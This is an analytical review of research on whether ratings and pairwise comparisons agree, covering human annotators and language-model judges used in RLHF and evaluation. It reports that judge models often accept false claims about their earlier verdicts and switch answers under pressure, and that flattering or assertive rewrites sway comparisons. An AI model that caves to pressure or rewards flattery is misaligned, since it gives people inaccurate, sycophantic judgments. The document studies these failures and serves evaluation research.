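Psychologists have studied the opposite effect, of choices on later ratings, for much longer. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two that they had rated similarly, and rate the items again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise relative to the rejected item's. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good item can reduce this discomfort by deciding that it was less good than they had thought.

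In 2010, Chen and Risen argued that the ratings could move apart even if the choice changed nothing. Suppose Ana rates two posters 5 each, although she likes one a point more. With a comparison error of 1, she will choose the poster she prefers 84% of the time. When she rates the posters again, she will score that one a point higher on average.

Over many such cases, the chosen poster will score higher than the rejected one on the second rating by an average of 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 1 = 0.68 points. Before the choice, the gap was zero. A researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that choosing had changed Ana's preferences, even though they stayed the same.

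Chen and Risen claimed that this would happen under any model that meets a few natural assumptions. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* argues that their proof contains mistakes that cannot be fixed. This leaves the general claim unproven, but the poster example does not depend on it. Ratings also move apart in simulations with fixed preferences and noisy answers.

One solution is to have another group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice cannot have affected their second ratings, but those ratings will still show the false effect. In the poster example, the poster they later choose will score 0.68 points higher in their second rating. If the gap is 0.90 in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second, choosing added only 0.22 points.

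Another solution is to use choices that don't reveal existing preferences. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rated faces from 1 to 8 and then saw pairs of them for about a hundredth of a second before other images covered them. They chose the face they preferred from each pair, although they could barely have seen either one, and then rated the faces again. If people could not see the faces well enough to choose by preference, a rise in the ratings of the chosen faces is hard to explain by a preference they already had. The researchers conclude that even arbitrary choices made people like the chosen faces more.

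In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of studies designed to avoid the false effect, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman conclude that choosing does change preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) think the evidence that uninformative choices have this effect has serious shortcomings. They found no support for the effect in a large preregistered online experiment in which people's decisions about risk affected their pay. The disagreement may come partly from the different settings, since a slight change in how much people like a face costs them no money.

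Choosing can also affect ratings by making people look for differences. McCarty and Shrum (2000) studied surveys in which people rate personal values, such as security and self-respect, and often mark nearly all of them as very important. People who first picked the most and least important values used more of the rating scale afterward. This leaves fewer ties, which could make the ratings more useful.

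These findings make it harder to measure carry-over from ratings. A group that compares first provides comparisons unaffected by ratings, but those comparisons may affect its later ratings. To find out how ratings and comparisons would order the items without influencing each other, researchers should use the ratings from the group that rates first and the comparisons from the group that compares first.

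### Whether people remember their answers

People must remember an earlier answer to stay consistent with it on purpose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied how well people keep track of their choices between AI answers. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, they had to explain their choice. Four of those times, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had picked.

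People did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces, and people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

Failing to object does not mean that people had forgotten everything about their choice. Wu sorted their explanations into four groups:

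| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

When people did not object but gave specific reasons, 62% of their explanations fitted their original choice. Some may have decided what to write before the page changed, since they knew they would often have to explain themselves. Others may have noticed that something was wrong but trusted the page or didn't bother to complain. When Wu also counted answers to a final questionnaire, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps. Language models did most of the sorting, so the division between specific and vague reasons is less certain, although they agreed perfectly on which explanations contained an objection.

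Wu's results make it less likely that people stay consistent by deliberately checking each new choice against a clear memory of earlier ones. If they often fail to challenge a false record seconds after choosing, they are unlikely to remember dozens of scores after a long session. But the 34.5% whose reasons fitted their real choice show that an earlier judgment can affect what people write even when they don't report a mismatch. Wu tested memory for choices, not ratings, and someone may remember giving an answer the only 7 of the day better than they remember which of two similar answers they preferred.

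Wu argues that the findings challenge the assumption that people's preferences are stable enough for training AI systems. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the swap happened after people had chosen, and the recorded choice was still their own. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of such records are wrong, or even that people would choose differently if asked again. Showing them the same pairs a second time would measure how often their choices change.

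But false records can influence later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face later, and others in which reversing people's recorded political views changed how they intended to vote. To test in a similar way whether ratings carry over, researchers could show people altered versions of their earlier scores just before a comparison and see whether their choices followed the altered scores. This would separate the effect of the number from that of the person's real opinion, but people who noticed the change might stop trusting the task.

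Wu also tested 15 judge models. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, then received a message saying it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could reread their first reply, so the test measured whether they used that text more than whether they remembered their choice.

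In another version, the models gave their choice without reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, although Wu's abstract gives the impression that this was typical. Six models almost always rejected the false statement in both versions. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, so newer judge models may behave differently.

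Direct pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the model which answer it had chosen, then said the other one was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the 13 models tested correctly on this, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. A judge model may therefore reverse an earlier judgment that it can still read, so leaving its ratings in the text does not guarantee consistent comparisons.

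Researchers can control whether a judge model has access to its earlier ratings when it compares two answers. If the comparison takes place in a new conversation without the ratings, the model has no earlier scores to follow. If the ratings stay in the conversation, they could affect the comparison. Researchers could measure this effect directly by running both versions on the same pairs, without the delay that human raters would need to forget their scores.

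### A design that would isolate the effect

To isolate carry-over in people, researchers could randomly assign them to four groups that judge the same items:

| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Rate first | Rate each item | Compare pairs |
| Read first | Read each item without scoring it | Compare pairs |
| Compare first | Compare pairs | Rate each item |
| Retest | Compare pairs | Compare the same pairs again |

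The most important test compares people who rate the items first with people who only read them first, because the two groups differ only in whether they score the items. Both groups should spend about the same time on each item, because people may read more carefully when they know they have to give a score.

People in the compare-first and retest groups compare the items without having rated any first, and the retest group also provides the benchmark for random error.

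The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of groups, because carry-over will barely change the majority's choices if ratings and comparisons favour the same item. In the worked example, a study would need about 2,200 people per group, each making one comparison, to have the usual 80% chance of finding the rise from 69% to 73% statistically significant.

A study needs far fewer people if it uses pairs on which the two methods are known to disagree, such as Hsee's music dictionaries. Suppose the larger, torn dictionary is better by 0.5 points in a direct comparison, but people who rate the dictionaries separately rate it one point lower than the other. With *σ* at 1, people who have not rated the dictionaries would choose the larger one 69% of the time. If *w* is 0.5, the lower rating would cancel its advantage, and people who had rated both first would choose it 50% of the time. About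 100 people per group would be enough to detect this difference.

The researchers could also shuffle the items before the first task. Hitczenko's results suggest that moving an item further down the list would lower its rating slightly, for reasons unrelated to its quality. If the item then also lost more comparisons, the lower rating might have affected them. The group that only reads the items should see them in the same shuffled orders, because an item's position could affect people's opinion of it even if they never rate it.

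Finally, some people should compare the items immediately after rating them and others a few days later. If people are relying on scores they remember, the effect should fade as they forget them. If rating has changed what they look for in an item, the effect could last much longer.

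## Studies of people who judge AI outputs

Bansal and colleagues' study, presented in 2024 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the most often cited on whether ratings and comparisons of AI outputs agree. The people who compared answers had not rated them first, so earlier ratings can't have biased their comparisons.

The researchers collected about 5,200 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five short answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and compared the answers, producing both kinds of judgment for 42,000 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 of the pairs and the 1,000 answers in them. Four workers rated each answer and four compared each pair, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments, chosen at random. Both tasks had the same instructions, which were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness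 as well as one's own opinion.

### Ties and reversals in the published counts

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both tasks | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both tasks | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Strict reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |

If one-sided ties count as disagreement, ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) One-sided ties make up about three-quarters of the disagreement for people and 85% for the model.

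Among pairs with a winner in both the ratings and the comparison, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The figure for people comes from only about 207 pairs, so the true rate could be between about 28% and 41%. Error alone would produce a 34% rate if ratings and comparisons each favored the better answer 78% of the time.

People's ratings and comparisons matched on 40.6% of pairs. They would have matched on 33% if they were unrelated but produced each result as often as they did here. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (40.6 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is a perfect match. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, kappa is 0.06.

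Almost all of this small agreement is about which answer wins, because equal ratings barely predicted ties in the comparisons. People's ratings were equal on 43% of the pairs that other people called equal in a comparison, and on 40% of the pairs where the comparison had a winner. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 59% and 56%.

Rounding may have caused some of the tied ratings. In the paper's examples, an answer's rating is the average of three people's scores, rounded to a whole number, so averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both become 6. In the comparisons, people could choose a tie by clicking "Equally Good/Bad", which they were told to use sparingly. But a tie for GPT-3.5-Turbo meant that its choice had changed with the order of the answers, as it did on 47.1% of pairs.

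### Different people in each task

Thirteen people did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons, so the study can't show how often any person contradicted their own ratings. Later papers sometimes mistakenly treat the two groups as one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that the ratings and comparisons disagreed even though they came from the same annotators.

Differences between people could explain much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. When a tie on only one side counts as half a match, ratings matched comparisons 63% of the time, about as often as one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others' (62.7%). But the 63% figure combines three people's judgments on each side, and a majority of three is more reliable than one person. If all pairs are equally hard, a 62.7% match rate implies that one person is right about 71% of the time and a majority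 of three about 80%. Two separate majorities would then match on about 68% of pairs, five points more than ratings and comparisons did.

The way the study collected ratings could explain part of that gap. Each answer was a separate task, so a strict group might have rated one answer in a pair and a lenient group the other. Rounding also removed small differences.

With half credit for one-sided ties, kappa is 0.16 between ratings and comparisons. It is about 0.17 between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others', assuming that both chose "equal" equally often. This also suggests that the low kappa between ratings and comparisons mostly reflects how little people agreed about these answers, even when they all made comparisons.

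Experts also disagree about AI answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, in which two experts and two crowd workers judged every pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, but they used a five-point preference scale, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two answers. The experts and crowd workers still ranked the six models in the same order. Averaging over thousands of pairs can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers, especially with only six models to rank.

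GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons agreed no better than people's did. Differences between people can't explain the model's disagreements, because the same model did both tasks. The researchers also ran it at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same output each time, so random variation between runs can't explain much either.

But the rating prompt required the model to think step by step before giving a number, while the comparison prompt required it to print only its choice. Some of the disagreement could come from this difference, and some from the model's sensitivity to the order of the answers. In smaller tests, ratings and comparisons disagreed on 54% of pairs for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of about four points. All of these models are far behind current ones.

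### Whether the scale is to blame

Bansal and colleagues also showed annotators both answers in a pair together and had them score each from 1 to 7. The order of these scores differed from the order of the original ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, nearly the same rate as for pairwise comparisons.

Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the change from a scale to a choice can't be the only reason the orders differ. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers together. This would resemble the laboratory reversals between separate and joint evaluation.

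This result is weaker evidence than it appears. Two unrelated sets of ratings, each with ties as frequent as in people's original ratings, would have disagreed on about 66% of pairs, not much more than 58%. A second set of ratings given one at a time might also have disagreed with the first on 58% of pairs, but the paper doesn't report this figure. It also doesn't report how often the paired ratings agreed with direct comparisons, which would show the effect of the scale when people see both answers together.

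The methods conflicted more often when answers were close in quality. The answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when people's ratings and comparisons favoured the same answer, and by 1.28 points in strict reversals. Random error would produce this pattern, but so would a response-mode effect, because a small shift in one direction is more likely to change the order of two similar answers.

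Bansal and colleagues also had separate groups of people explain their ratings and comparisons of 100 answers. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer had a blank, and the second was a long story that broke several other rules. The first answer was rated 4, 4 and 5. The second was rated 2, 1 and 2, by people who listed the rules it broke. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them explained that it made a riddle and that the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

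This looks like a real response-mode effect, although the order reversed by only a single vote. The raters checked each answer against the instructions, while at least one person comparing the answers cared more about which was more interesting.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. One answer got ratings of 6, 7 and 5 and the other got 7, 6 and 7, but two of the three comparisons favored the first. The paper reports that the rejected answer seemed "a bit unnatural" beside the preferred one, but the person who used those words was describing both answers and had voted for the rejected one.

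### Reward models trained on each kind of judgment

If ratings and comparisons are noisy measures of the same underlying quality, a reward model that learns this quality well should do well whether people rate or compare the outputs it chooses. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human judgments for training, so they used judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It matched the majority of three people in 60.5% of comparisons, almost as often as a fourth person did (62.7%).

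For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-64. People then judged the chosen answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by rating them separately. A tie counted as half a win. In the direct comparisons, an answer picked at random from the 64 won 33.9% of the time. The table shows how much each reward model improved on random picking, in percentage points.

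| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating | +5 | About +4 |

Training on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared outputs. That lead is about twice its standard error, which puts it near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Training on ratings led by about one point when people rated outputs, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that, for human judges, the better kind of training data depends on how they judge the results, but it doesn't show that the ranking reverses.

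Equal ratings also pull win rates towards 50%, which makes gains look smaller when people rate. This could explain part of the drop from 11.2 points to about 4, but it should also have reduced the other model's gain, which barely changed.

The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judges the answers. The next table gives win rates against DaVinci-003 in three further versions of the experiment.

| Version | Judge compares: trained on ratings | Judge compares: trained on comparisons | Judge rates: trained on ratings | Judge rates: trained on comparisons |
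|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another type of reward model (RoBERTa-Large) | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| The same, with ratings converted to pairs before training | 45% | 47.3% | 46% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca-7B trained further on the chosen answers | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

In every version, the reward model did better when its training data matched the way GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the results. In the second row, both reward models learned from pairs, so the training method can't explain the difference. The gaps in the third row are only about one point and could be due to chance.

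Random error in the training labels would not produce this pattern, because it would make a reward model worse under both kinds of judgment. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model could have learned tendencies specific to one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompts, such as one that appeared only when the prompt had it reason before rating. These results are therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings differ systematically from its comparisons, but they don't show that people's ratings and comparisons differ in the same way.

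### Scores before rankings in InstructGPT

Some developers have had the same people rate AI outputs and then compare them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a model it trained with RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors to label outputs. For each output, a contractor gave a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI encouraged ties when two outputs seemed similar.

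Each ranking covered four to nine outputs. OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. It trained the reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, not on the 1-to-7 scores.

Comparisons from one ranking are not independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons across prompts, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Processing each prompt's comparisons together solved the problem.

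If labellers relied on their scores when ranking, one mistaken score could affect many comparisons. With nine outputs, each one appears in eight comparisons, so an output scored too high could win several it should have lost. But a labeller who ranks without scoring can also misplace an output, with the same effect on the comparisons.

The yes-or-no questions could also have changed which qualities labellers gave weight to in the rankings. Developers might want this, since it makes labellers apply the developers' criteria, but the comparisons would then depend partly on which questions labellers had answered beforehand.

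OpenAI does not report results from any group that ranked outputs without scoring them, so the size of any carry-over is unknown. It can't be inferred from agreement rates either. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and people from a separate group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier worked example, carry-over raised each person's chance of picking the better item from 69% to 73%, which would raise agreement between two people only from 57% to 61%. A different mix of prompts could easily hide a change of that size.

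### Asking the same person again

The 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is low for the task. People judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they should have had a good idea of what they wanted. The answers came from much newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The researchers also used a language model to screen 100 pairs for each person and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences.

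Some of the 24 choices that people did not repeat may have changed from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the opposite preference. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the true rate at which people repeat their choices could be from about 57% to 78%.

The gap in retest agreement between strong and slight preferences could arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences when they built their reward model, leaving 291 of 673 pairs with a winner. This probably removes noise, but it also removes the pairs on which ratings and comparisons are most likely to conflict. An agreement rate calculated from the remaining pairs would therefore overstate agreement across the whole dataset.

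In Bansal and colleagues' study, ratings and comparisons agreed on 66% of the pairs that had a winner in both tasks, close to the 68% that the retest benchmark predicts for equally repeatable ratings. The similarity is only a rough guide, because their figure combines several people's judgments of much weaker answers, while the benchmark describes one person's judgments.

### Whether people have a preference to report

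In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not reflect a real preference. They draw on decades of research on surveys and decisions, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion and had answered only because someone asked. They also draw on the view, familiar from the debate over laboratory reversals, that people often construct a preference while answering.

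Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference depends on what the person happened to notice. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing question. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. If a preference is constructed, neither the ratings nor the comparisons necessarily give the correct order.

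The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request was. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

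They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The rate across all pairs is only 20%, so if both figures are right, a minority of annotators must have supplied most of the consistent pairs. The 56% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of unreliable ratings.

The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to the same model's identical answers to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences.

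These percentages describe only cases already chosen for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. The researchers also based the classification partly on the subject of the conversation, because they assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a routine greeting. That assumption largely explains why they classified all the inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

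PluriHarms examined three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores a person gave a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Because there were only three pairs, the results could depend heavily on those particular requests.

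Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out as random errors would when developers combine many annotations. Less consistent people gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and for 18.6% of requests, removing these people changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The less consistent people may still have been right. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict people may look more consistent because of how they use the scale. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this problem.

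Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among people who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and subject in ways that carelessness wouldn't predict. They also argue that better statistical models wouldn't be enough to handle the errors, because such models would still treat a missing preference and an unstable one as the same kind of noise. They accept that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that is worth learning from. They acknowledge that they don't know how common the problem is, or whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

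Their argument applies less clearly to comparisons. Both datasets contain ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

The 68% retest agreement doesn't show how many comparisons reflect a preference. People would agree with themselves that often if they had a weak preference on every pair and followed it 80% of the time. They would also do so if they had no preference on 64% of pairs and chose at random, but always gave the same answer on the rest. Asking four times would barely distinguish these cases, since people would give the same answer every time on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second. If they were asked ten times, the figures would be 11% and 36%, but by then they would probably remember their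 earlier choices.

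## Language models as judges: scores against comparisons

Developers use judge models to label training data and rank AI systems, and as with people, they can ask for ratings or pairwise comparisons. Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and found that each model's ratings agreed with its comparisons on at most half of the pairs. Newer judge models also show mismatches, but the possible causes differ somewhat from those for people.

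A judge model has no memory between separate requests, so carry-over can't explain a mismatch between its scores and its comparisons unless the prompt includes the earlier scores. Tiredness and differences in taste between two groups of raters can't explain it either.

At a temperature of zero, a judge model also has little random error, so its retest agreement is close to 100%. Its scores and comparisons still often disagree, because many of its errors are consistent reactions to a particular prompt, which repeating the prompt can't reveal. The retest benchmark therefore overestimates how often its scores and comparisons match.

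In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. In a smaller test with ten of the pairs, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. If two wordings of the same comparison disagree that often, a similar amount of disagreement between scores and comparisons is weak evidence that asking for a score instead of a comparison changes the model's judgment.

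### Few distinct scores

A judge model may use so few of the values on a long scale that many answers tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompts, its scores were tied 59.8% of the time. When it compared the same pairs directly and could call a tie, it did so only 3.9% of the time. Ratings and comparisons therefore disagree on at least 55.9% of these pairs, if a tie under only one method counts as disagreement.

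Yagubyan found a similar pattern. The two judge models often picked a winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. He suggests that comparisons exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. But both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scale may have had too little room at the top to show real differences.

Landesberg's results support the second explanation, at least for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which a set of reference scores favoured one answer. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it agreed with the reference scores 78.5% of the time. If the scores had been tied because GPT-5 couldn't tell the answers apart, it should have agreed only about half the time. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier dataset, and they may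 not match what people would prefer.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the lost detail without asking for a comparison. Before a judge model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. It will usually print a 5 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9. TrustJudge scores answers by such averages, which it calculates on a 100-point scale and converts back to the original scale.

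The table shows how often scores conflicted with comparisons before and after this change. The researchers used about 10,800 pairs of answers. "Standard" scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

| Judge model | Conflict with standard scores | Conflict with TrustJudge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% |

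Wang and colleagues describe these conflicts as cases where the lower-scored answer wins the comparison, but their measure also counts every case where the answers tie under one method and not the other. Some of the improvement would therefore occur even if the extra detail were meaningless. Tossing a coin whenever the scores tied but the comparison had a winner would turn half of those conflicts into matches. If such ties made up 17 percentage points of Llama-3.1-70B's 23% conflict rate, coin tosses could produce the whole drop.

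Some evidence suggests that the extra detail is useful. The researchers used each kind of score to choose preferred and rejected answers for training another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model won 24.2% of comparisons on a standard test with TrustJudge scores, against 20.9% with five-point scores. The paper's text gives a gain of 16.2 points, but that is relative to the model before any of this training.

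### Position bias and circles

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, found a strong position bias in the models they tested, along with many preferences that did not fit any consistent order. Scoring answers one at a time avoids position bias because the prompt contains only one answer.

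Suppose a judge model scores answer A 6 and answer B 5, then compares them in both orders with these probabilities:

| Order in the prompt | Picks A | Calls a tie | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| B first | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Sum | 110% | 10% | 80% |

If the judge model gives its most likely verdict each time, it picks whichever of A and B comes first. A researcher who runs the comparison only with A first finds a match with the scores, and one who runs it only with B first finds a strict reversal. The usual precaution is to run both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ, which makes this pair a one-sided tie. TrustJudge instead adds each verdict's probabilities from the two orders and takes the verdict with the largest total, which here is a win for A, in line with the scores.

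Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, which won a majority on 72% of pairs. The order was random, but the paper uses "A" both for one particular answer and for whichever answer came first, so the 72% may partly reflect a preference for one model's answers.

Ties from position bias can also make a set of comparisons inconsistent. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A should tie with C, but the judge model may pick A over C. Wang and colleagues count both these cases and circles as inconsistencies. With the usual two-order method, GPT-4o produced at least one inconsistency in 24.3% of sets of five answers, and most inconsistencies across models involved ties. Adding the probabilities reduced GPT-4o's rate to 6.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

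No set of scores can match inconsistent comparisons completely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes measuring this unavoidable mismatch by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all the comparisons to fit one order, with ties allowed. If answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the count is one.

These problems matter less when one answer is much better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge model's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on the gap in quality between the answers. It also argues that the pairs responsible for most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking AI systems. The overall ranking can therefore be reliable even when the conflict rate on close pairs is high.

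### Features that should not matter

Comparisons are more sensitive than scores, but they can also pick up irrelevant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time when the judges compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

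Some rewrites may have improved an answer in other ways, such as by making it clearer, and a neutral rewrite would have helped to separate these effects. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because a program could check which verdict was correct. Each prompt set three formatting rules, and the judge models had to consider only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed all three, the correct verdict was a tie.

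| Judge model | Ties in comparisons | Ties in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |

For every model, at least 80% of these pairs had tied scores but a winner in the comparison. Landesberg's study found the same pattern, but here the scores were right and the comparisons were wrong. The share of pairs tied under only one method therefore can't show which method is better.

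Tripathi and colleagues also gave a more assertive tone to answers that broke one, two or three of the rules. The two largest judge models then became much worse at picking the correct answer in comparisons, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. Their accuracy with scores barely changed. So scores are safer when the criterion is clear and style should not count, while comparisons are more useful when real differences are too small to change a score.

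Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that direct comparison increased judge models' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. Their solution, PRePair, has the model reason about each answer separately before comparing them, which improved its comparisons on a test designed to mislead judges. PRePair resembles the group in the four-group design for people that first reads the items without rating them, because the model considers each answer separately but doesn't necessarily score it. The result suggests that considering each answer first can improve a comparison.

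### Agreement between two judge models

Another way to test the two methods is to see which one makes different judge models agree more. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, judge six AI-written replies to each of 300 personal situations. The task was to identify the reply closest in approach to a human reply, rather than the best advice. Approach meant how comforting or challenging a reply was and how well it supported the person's own judgment.

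With separate scores, each judge model scored the approach of every reply, including the human one, and the researchers used the scores to calculate which AI replies were closest to the human reply. With direct comparisons, each judge model judged how each AI reply differed from the human reply. Excluding ties, the two judge models agreed on which of two AI replies was closer for 74.6% of pairs with separate scores and 87.7% with direct comparisons.

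These figures measure agreement between judge models, not between one model's scores and its own comparisons. Two models could agree because they share a bias, but direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings better, with 73% accuracy against 63% to 69% for separate scores.

The gap was larger for pairs chosen as training data. When one judge model used direct comparisons to pick pairs with a clear difference, the other agreed on which item ranked higher 87% to 90% of the time. With separate scores, it agreed only 47% to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

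Each direct comparison averaged the results from two orders, which probably accounts for some of the advantage. But Kumar and colleagues estimate that reaching a correlation of 0.8 between the judge models would take about seven judgments per reply with separate scores and only 1.6 with direct comparisons, or 3.2 if each comparison counts as two judgments.

The advantage may not extend to other criteria. When the judge models scored the quality of the advice instead of its approach, their separate scores were already more reliable. For replies from the same model, the scores correlated at 0.59 for quality and 0.36 for approach.

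### Earlier scores left in the prompt

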